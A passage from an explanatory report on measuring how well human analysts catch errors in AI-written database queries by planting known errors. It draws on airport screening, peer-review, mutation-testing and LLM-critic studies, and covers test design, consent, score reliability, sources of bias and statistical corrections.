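Planted flaws of this kind measure reviewers without training them, so Schroter and colleagues also trained two of their three groups, one face to face and the other with a self-study package. ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes new ways of publishing in the life sciences, reports that both trained groups found significantly more major errors afterwards, but that this advantage was gone six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect on the quality of reports, though results varied widely between trials.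 If the same holds for data analysts, a single course is unlikely to keep them vigilant for long, and regular feedback, as at airports, might work better.

### A field test for AI-generated queries

Gan and Gan propose planting errors but give no results from an organisation that has tried it on AI output. Two experiments from 2026 came close. Hutchison and colleagues inserted wrong lines into the code a tool suggested to students, and Epping and colleagues mixed pictures with known answers into ordinary image labelling. A team that wants to test its own reviewers can borrow most of what it needs from airports and journals.

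Suppose ten analysts review 500 AI-written queries a month, of which 25 are wrong. One person outside their reporting line, perhaps in internal audit, keeps the list of planted errors. For each item the list gives the correct query, the altered one, both results, the reviewer and an expiry time. A deputy has a copy, so that planted errors don't stay in the system if the keeper falls ill. The analysts' manager doesn't see the list, because they might then drop hints or watch certain people more closely.

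It is safest to plant errors in answers that nobody needs. A few managers from other departments agree to send in questions that the keeper has already answered and had checked. The AI system writes its query as usual. The keeper confirms that the query is right, plants an error in some cases, and puts the analysis in the review queue with the others. If an analyst approves 550 as the value of the paid orders when it should be 350, the answer goes to a manager who knows it may be false. If the keeper altered answers to real requests instead, someone would have to wait while the keeper worked out the correct result, and any error the analyst missed would reach a person who might act on it.

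Some of these requests must have correct answers. Otherwise an analyst who notices that a question is odd, or that a certain manager keeps asking questions, can reject the answer without checking it. With 15 wrong answers and 45 correct ones a month, the test takes the team about ten hours at ten minutes per review. It also raises the share of wrong analyses from 5% to 7.1% (40 of 560). For reviewers with a d' of 2 who weigh misses and false alarms equally, this raises the optimal catch rate from 32% to 39%. The test therefore slightly changes the catch rate it measures, as threat image projection does on purpose.

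If the company has an automated checker, the keeper also has to decide whether to plant errors before it runs, which tests the checker and the analysts together, or after, which tests only the analysts.

The review software provides a second safeguard. When an analyst approves an analysis, the software compares it with the keeper's list before sending it anywhere, and cancels delivery if it contains a planted error. This can still fail if the analyst pastes the figure into a chat message before clicking "approve" or saves it to a shared dashboard. To limit the damage, several precautions are worth taking:

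- Planted queries run on a copy of the database and can only read data, never change it.
- The software removes every planted analysis at the end of the day, whether or not anyone has opened it.
- The keeper searches shared files and dashboards for the wrong figures and contacts anyone who may have seen them.
- Payroll, medical decisions and official filings are off limits, because a wrong figure there may be impossible to take back.

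If a planted figure reaches someone who might use it, the keeper corrects it immediately and stops the test until the team knows how it got out.

Airports tell screeners straight away whether a suspicious object was fictional. This is good for training, but Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through projection may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that nothing was added. Similarly, an analyst who objects to a query could drop a correct objection when the software shows that the query has no planted error. It is better to have a second analyst examine every objection as if the error were natural, and to have the keeper reveal the planted errors at the end of the week, when colleagues who might have passed on a warning have also finished their reviews. People learn less from weekly feedback than from immediate feedback, so a team that cares mainly about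 training might prefer to give it immediately.

### Keeping the scores away from appraisals

Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores. Buser and colleagues calculated how many images each screener must see before the scores are reliable enough for such decisions. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but decisions about individuals need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Averaged over the eight half-year periods, the airport needed 125 images per screener to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. In the last half-year, when most screeners scored highly and differed little, nobody had seen enough images to reach 0.9.

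In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommended combining a lot of data before judging a screener and using a large library of representative items.

In the invented team, each analyst would see only 18 planted errors a year. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

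new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Buser and colleagues found that the formula fitted their data well. Before scores became very high, the airport needed about 100 images for a reliability of 0.7. With 18 errors, k is 0.18 and the formula gives a reliability of about 0.3. If analysts and planted errors vary as much as screeners and images do, about 70% of the variance in the analysts' yearly scores would be due to chance, and reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take roughly ten years.

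The team can therefore learn a lot about itself but very little about any one member. The manager should get only team totals for each kind of error, such as added joins and missing filters. Analysts can see their own results privately, and the keeper deletes the names once everyone has had that chance. Before the test starts, the company should put these rules in writing, along with a promise not to use the results for appraisals or pay. Without these rules, analysts have a reason to reject anything doubtful.

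### Consent, deception and trust

The airport screeners knew the system was testing them, but not when. Analysts can agree to the same arrangement. A notice might tell them that for the next six months some requests will be made up, some answers will contain deliberate errors, and only the keeper will see individual scores. The test would still deceive analysts about particular requests, but not about its existence. Godlee and colleagues' result is limited evidence that telling people about the test would make little difference to how well they check, since reviewers who knew about the study did about as well as those who didn't.

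Analysts are less free to refuse a test at work than in a laboratory, because the person asking is usually their employer. They should be able to decline without giving their manager a reason, and the keeper should then send them no test requests. The keeper should report how many declined, because the catch rate covers only those who took part. The managers whose names are used on test requests also have to agree, as does whoever is responsible for the data.

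Planting errors in secret can cause serious problems. Researchers who sent deliberately faulty code to the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, withdrew their paper after the Linux Foundation discovered that they hadn't obtained appropriate consent. The people checking the code hadn't agreed to spend their time on it, and the software they maintain runs on other people's computers.

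In the debriefing, the keeper shows each analyst the planted error, the correct query and where the two differ. Analysts must be able to dispute the result. If an analyst shows that the "correct" query was wrong, or that finding the error required information that nobody had provided, the keeper corrects the list and the score. Similarly, after each covert test, the airport's staff discussed the outcome with the screeners involved, and the quality control team looked at the X-ray image again to reassess how hard the item had been to see.

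The debriefing also has to separate the keeper's errors from the AI system's. An analyst who has seen a dozen wrong totals may conclude that the system is getting worse, when the keeper planted half of them. A more serious danger is that an analyst sees a strange total, assumes it is a test and approves it, expecting the software to catch it. The notice should say that every approval counts as real, and the keeper should never count an error as caught because the analyst says "I thought it was a test."

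The studies by Buser and colleagues and by Godlee and colleagues measured detection, but not how people felt about those testing them. A company could run a short anonymous survey before and after the first month, asking analysts whether they trust the AI system, their manager and the requests they receive. If trust in the requests drops sharply, analysts may be spending their time looking for fakes.

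### Cheaper alternatives

A team can learn much of this without putting false answers in its live queue.

| Method | What happens to a missed error | What reviewers believe | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting in the live queue | The software stops it | Any analysis might be a test | Catch rate and false-alarm rate at work |
| Replaying past analyses | Nothing, since the decision is long past | They are being tested | Catch rate and false-alarm rate when people know |
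| Parallel review of copies | Nothing, since only the other reviewer's verdict counts | The analysis may be live | Nearly the same as planting, for twice the review time |
| Auditing accepted work | It may already have done harm | Their work is ordinary | Natural errors that got through |

Replaying is the easiest method to organise. The keeper plants errors in some of last year's analyses and has other people review them. Old queries have to run on the data as they were at the time, because a total that has changed since could reveal the planted error or create a new one. The keeper can also include natural errors that somebody found after the analysis was approved. These are valuable because a reviewer missed them, but errors that nobody has found yet may be harder to catch.

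In parallel review, one analyst reviews the real answer and another reviews a copy that may contain a planted error. The manager receives only the first analyst's version, so a planted error can't reach the manager as long as the second analyst can't write to the manager directly and the two analysts don't compare notes. When the copy has no planted error, two people have independently reviewed the same work, and any objection that only one of them raises is worth a closer look.

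An audit can estimate the catch rate without deceiving anyone. Suppose the analysts send back 20 of the month's 500 queries, 18 of which are wrong, and accept the other 480. An auditor rechecks a random 60 of the accepted queries and finds 3 wrong, or 5%. At that rate, 24 of the 480 would be wrong, so the analysts would have caught 18 of 42 wrong queries, or 43%. But with only 3 errors in the sample, the true error rate among accepted queries could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%, which puts the catch rate between 21% and 78%. After six months at the same rates, the auditor would have found 18 errors in 360 queries, and the range for the catch rate would narrow to about 33% to 56%.

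An audit also finds real mistakes that people can still correct, which planting errors does not. The auditor should work out the answer before reading the query, as a tester should when choosing an analysis to alter. A team could start by auditing 60 accepted queries a month and replaying a set of old ones, and plant errors in the live queue only if the two methods give very different catch rates.

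## Do planted-error tests overstate or understate real vigilance?

A planted-error test can overstate or understate how well people catch errors at work. A team that catches 50% of planted errors might catch 20% of the AI system's mistakes on the job, because they are busy and mistakes are rare, or 80%, because they know the data and can ask the manager what the question meant. Some differences between a test and a job change how well reviewers tell wrong analyses from correct ones (measured by d'). Others change only how readily they object. A test that makes people readier to object overstates both their catch rate and their false-alarm rate.

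### Why the result may be too high

People in a test expect mistakes. In an experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found far more security flaws in the same code when told that the researchers were interested in security. In Godlee and colleagues' trial, however, journal reviewers who knew about the study did no better than those who didn't. The two results are compatible if a hint about what to look for helps reviewers more than knowing they are being studied.

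Errors are also more common in most tests than at work, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The evidence for this effect is strong, but it comes from searches of X-rays and other images.

A test also removes the distractions of an ordinary day. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their coding experiment, one person described giving an AI agent an instruction, doing something else, and returning only to look at what it had built. Another watched YouTube while the agent worked and said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." The 36 people in the experiment sat at a laptop with one task at a time, wearing glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate, yet they fixed only 39% of the silent defects. They would probably not have done better if they had been rushed or distracted, though nobody measured this.

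### Why the result may be too low

Reviewers often know their own organisation's data better than any data a tester gives them. The experts in *EntSQL* did far better once they had a note of the company's rule. Without such a note, an outsider may miss an error that a manager at the company would notice at once.

A participant also loses little by approving a wrong total. One programmer in the coding experiment told Dissanayake and colleagues that "these tasks felt low stakes" and that they would have checked a serious task more. Several people in the earlier interviews said they also check more carefully at work when the stakes are higher. But such remarks don't show how many more errors they would have caught, and the small bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no meaningful difference. Many work tasks feel low stakes too, so this bias matters most for jobs where mistakes have serious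 consequences.

Time and tools can matter more. Queen and colleagues' reviewers found far more planted errors when they had an AI assistant and the project's records. An analyst who can query the tables, search old reports and use an AI system will probably find more errors than the same analyst working from a printout.

A test also ends with the reviewer's verdict, whereas at work other people may still notice the mistake. Suppose reviewers pass half of the wrong analyses, and colleagues notice half of those before anyone acts on them. The reviewers' catch rate is 50%, but the organisation stops 75% of the errors. In this case, a test of individual reviewers measures their catch rate accurately but understates the organisation's. Reviewers who get later feedback could also learn what to look for.

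### Are planted errors easier or harder to find than natural ones?

Planted-error tests are biased towards easy questions. A tester can plant an error only in an analysis that was correct to begin with, so every planted error belongs to a question the AI system could answer. Natural errors come from questions it got wrong, which are probably more ambiguous or depend more on unwritten rules.

Venkat and Anjali made the most direct comparison for text-to-SQL, but they tested software, not people. Their automated checker gives each AI-written answer a confidence score. Depending on the score, users see the answer, see it with a warning, or don't see it at all. Some of the checks are fixed rules that detect faults such as a table that doesn't exist or a number in the text that the query never returned. Others use an AI judge, for example to assess whether the answer covers the whole question.

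The researchers designed four of their eight kinds of planted error for the fixed rules to catch and four for the judge. They also counted how often the checker withheld answers containing natural errors by GPT-5.1, the model that wrote the answers. The table adds d', calculated from the two rates in each row. For the planted errors, the correct answers are the original versions, before the errors were inserted.

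| Errors | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, for the fixed rules | 240 of 240 (100%) | 91 of 240 (38%) | About 3.2 |
| Planted, for the AI judge | 186 of 240 (78%) | 88 of 240 (37%) | 1.10 |
| Natural, first run on BIRD | 43.7% | 35.7% | 0.21 |
| Natural, second run on BIRD | 54% | 47% | 0.16 |
| Natural, on Spider | 55% | 49% | 0.15 |

The judge-based checks withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, depending on the kind of error, compared with 43.7% of those with natural errors. However, the checker had already withheld more than a third of the planted-error answers when they were correct. The gap remains in the d' column, which adjusts for this. The checker recognised planted errors reasonably well but was close to guessing on natural ones.

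One reason is that the planted errors came from the list of faults the checker's designers had in mind, and GPT-5.1 seldom made those mistakes. Answers that the judge flagged as misreading the question were usually wrong, but it flagged at most 5.5% of answers this way. More often, GPT-5.1 wrote a valid query with the wrong column or the wrong definition. The checker also compared five separate answers to each question, which reveals a misreading only if the model doesn't repeat it every time.

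Doubtful labels explain little of the gap. An AI model had labeled 410 natural answers wrong, and a more lenient version of it later judged 114 of them right. If those 114 were right, and the checker withheld them as often as other correct answers, it withheld about 47% of the remaining natural errors.

Venkat and Anjali conclude that planted-error tests overstate real-world detection and that testers should also report results on natural errors. They founded the company that makes the checker, and this conclusion doesn't make their product look better. Human reviewers may not show the same gap between planted and natural errors. A person with a fixed checklist works somewhat like this checker, but a person who asks the manager what "sales" means can find errors that aren't on any list.

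### The dispute over planted faults in software testing

Software researchers have argued for decades about the same problem in mutation testing. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared three kinds of fault. The first were real faults that people had found while testing and using Space, a European Space Agency program. The second were faults that experienced engineers wrote by hand into seven small programs, trying to make them realistic. The third were mutants, each with one small automatic change, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a statement.

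Andrews and colleagues then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for each program and counted the faults each set exposed. In the program Space, a typical set exposed 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults. In the seven small programs, the percentage of hand-written faults exposed was on average 22 points lower than the percentage of mutants exposed. They concluded that mutants were good substitutes for real faults, while hand-written faults were harder to find and made tests look worse than they were.

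The people who first collected the hand-written faults threw out about 38% of their candidates as too easy to detect and 18% as too hard. A tester who drops every planted query that the pilot reviewers catch does much the same. The comparison is weaker than the near-identical 75% and 76% suggest, because only Space had real faults, and it was more than eleven times as long as any of the other programs. The 38 real faults also exclude any that nobody noticed.

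Later studies supported using mutants in place of real faults, with reservations. René Just's *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* describes experiments, first published in 2014, with 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the program each set ran. For 73% of the real faults, adding a test that exposed the fault also exposed more mutants. The rest included faults that no standard mutation imitates, such as a wrong choice of algorithm.

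Individual mutants match real faults less closely. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* examined 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults, and called a mutant and a real fault coupled when the same tests failed for similar reasons. It reports strong coupling for only 9.92% of the mutants, though 51% of the real faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews earlier comparisons, including one by Patterson and colleagues, who concluded that mutants "may not be an effective surrogate for real faults".

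These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. If tests that find more mutants also find more real faults, researchers can use mutants to decide which of two sets of tests is better. But a set that detects 75% of the mutants won't necessarily detect 75% of the real faults. Similarly, a planted-error test of people might rank two displays correctly but give the wrong catch rate for both.

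The dispute also continues because real faults are hard to collect. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which researchers could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated collections of deep-learning bugs. For numerical code, *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cautions that the standard mutations may include too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few algorithmic errors. Errors planted in data analyses probably have the same imbalance, since it's easier to swap a sum for an average than to imitate a misunderstanding of what a company counts as a customer.

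Copying human mistakes may not make planted errors realistic. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) examined code from Codex, an early OpenAI model, and found that its bugs generally differed from those people make. Programmers described most of them as easy to diagnose. The exceptions were misread instructions and missing special cases, which were harder to diagnose and more like human errors. Codex is long out of date, but a tester could check whether these two kinds are the most common among a current system's mistakes.

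### Inserted and natural bugs in ChatGPT's code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared planted and natural errors using human reviewers. They were training an AI model to criticise code written by ChatGPT, and wanted to know whether it found more bugs than paid reviewers. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code.

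Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The natural bugs were ones that an earlier human rater had clearly described when marking down an answer.

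McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble catching inserted bugs than natural ones, and the inserted bugs were also more severe on average. Venkat and Anjali found the opposite for their checker, but the way McAleese and colleagues chose the bugs explains much of their result. They selected inserted bugs partly for getting past a critic, and their set included only natural bugs that a first rater had already caught.

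Another of their results shows that raters missed problems. Their AI critic looked for faults in ChatGPT answers that one rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without the critic's comments, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The critic had picked out the suspicious answers, so 24% isn't the share of "flawless" answers with serious faults. Most of the answers also weren't code. But raters evidently overlooked faults that they could recognise once the critic pointed them out.

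McAleese and colleagues also found that one version of their critic, trained on planted errors, did better relative to ordinary ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Analysts who get feedback only on planted errors could learn the same habit, and their scores would then rise faster than their ability to find the AI system's own mistakes.

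The models in this study are old, and a critic built on a current one would find more bugs, but the selection problem doesn't depend on the model. Natural errors collected from reviewers' past objections are too easy to find, so comparing planted errors with them makes the planted errors look harder than they are.

### Weighing the biases

| Difference between the test and the job | Measured catch rate | Strength of the evidence |
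|---|---|---|
| Reviewers expect mistakes | Too high | Moderate: hints about the type of flaw help a lot, but knowing about a study may not |
| Mistakes are common | Too high | Strong for searching images, untested for data analysis |
| Attention is undivided | Too high | Weak: interviews only |
| Planted errors are cruder than natural ones | Too high | Strong for one automated checker, unknown for people |
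| The data are unfamiliar | Too low | Moderate: knowing the company's rule helps, but no experiment varied experience with the tables |
| Little is at stake | Too low | Weak: people mention it, but a small bonus didn't help |
| Time and tools are limited | Too low | Moderate: one experiment with eight people |
| Colleagues and later feedback are absent | Too low | Weak: mostly reasoning |
| Testers chose the errors for subtlety | Too low | Strong: seen in software testing and in ChatGPT's code |

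Nobody can add up the biases in these rows, because their sizes are unknown and some depend on each other. But each bias is more likely in some tests than in others. If a finance team reviews analyses of its own tables with its usual software, unfamiliar data and missing tools don't lower the catch rate. If, in addition, half of the analyses are wrong and the tester hasn't filtered out the easy errors, the team's catch rate is probably higher in the test than at work. If outsiders review analyses of an unfamiliar database under a time limit, there is no good reason to expect the test to err in one direction rather than the other.

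### Correcting for the mix of errors

A tester can correct one of these biases with arithmetic, if the planted errors are of the right kinds but in the wrong proportions. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the wrong filters and 20% of the missing steps, and the test contains equal numbers of each. The overall catch rate is 50%. If an audit shows that only 20% of the AI system's own errors are wrong filters and 80% are missing steps, the rate to expect is:

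0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 20% = 32%

With more classes of error, the tester multiplies each class's catch rate by its share of the natural errors and adds the results to estimate the overall catch rate. In this example, moving ten percentage points of the natural errors from missing steps to wrong filters raises the estimate by six points, so an approximate mix is often good enough.

The shares must come from a thorough audit, not from the errors that reviewers found. If the AI system makes 100 mistakes in the proportions above, and reviewers catch them at the rates above, they will find 16 of the 20 wrong filters and 16 of the 80 missing steps. Their records will show equal numbers of each, so a tester who used those records as the natural mix would again estimate a 50% catch rate.

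If a full audit is too expensive, the tester can estimate the natural mix from the records by dividing the number of errors found in each category by that category's catch rate, the same calculation that estimates how many errors nobody found. Here, 16 / 0.8 gives 20 wrong filters and 16 / 0.2 gives 80 missing steps, which is the right mix. Litvak, who spread planted errors evenly across categories because nobody knows the natural mix in psychology papers, suggests a similar correction but notes that it fails for errors that no reviewer catches.

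Reweighting makes the result less precise because the rate for missing steps then counts for most of the result but comes from only half of the reviews. With 25 reviews of each kind of planted error, and treating the reviews as independent, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points for the even mix and 6.6 for the reweighted rate. If the tester knows the mix beforehand and plants 10 wrong filters and 40 missing steps, the standard error returns to 5.7 points.

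### What reweighting cannot fix

Reweighting can't correct for kinds of error that nobody planted, because the test has no catch rate for them. A tester can still estimate a range. If an audit finds that 15% of natural errors fit none of the planted classes, and the other 85% have the mix above, reviewers catch between 27% and 42% of all errors, depending on whether they catch none or all of the unplanted kinds. This range may be wrong if the auditor also fails to recognise some errors.

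Errors within one class can also differ in difficulty. The six silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues varied widely in this respect, so the 20% figure for missing steps may depend heavily on which steps the tester removed. If natural omissions are harder to see than planted ones, that figure is wrong for natural omissions, and giving omissions the right weight only increases its effect on the overall estimate.

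The text-to-SQL study shows that this can happen. The automated checker withheld at least 70% of the planted errors of each of the eight kinds, but only 43.7% of the natural errors on the same benchmark. Venkat and Anjali therefore couldn't have removed the gap by planting the same kinds of errors in different proportions. Either the natural errors included other kinds, or they were harder to detect than planted errors of the same kind.

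Reweighting also works only if people review the same way at work as in the test. In the example above, reweighting lowers the estimated catch rate to 32%. If reviewers at work need half a standard deviation more evidence before they object, because errors there are rarer, they catch 63% of the wrong filters and 9% of the missing steps, or 20% overall. If instead they know the data better, so that their d' is 0.5 higher, and raise as many false alarms as in the test, they catch 91% and 37%, or about 48% overall. The test results and the mix of errors are the same in both cases, so the tester needs evidence from ordinary work, such as an audit of accepted analyses or errors planted in the live queue, to tell which is closer to the truth.
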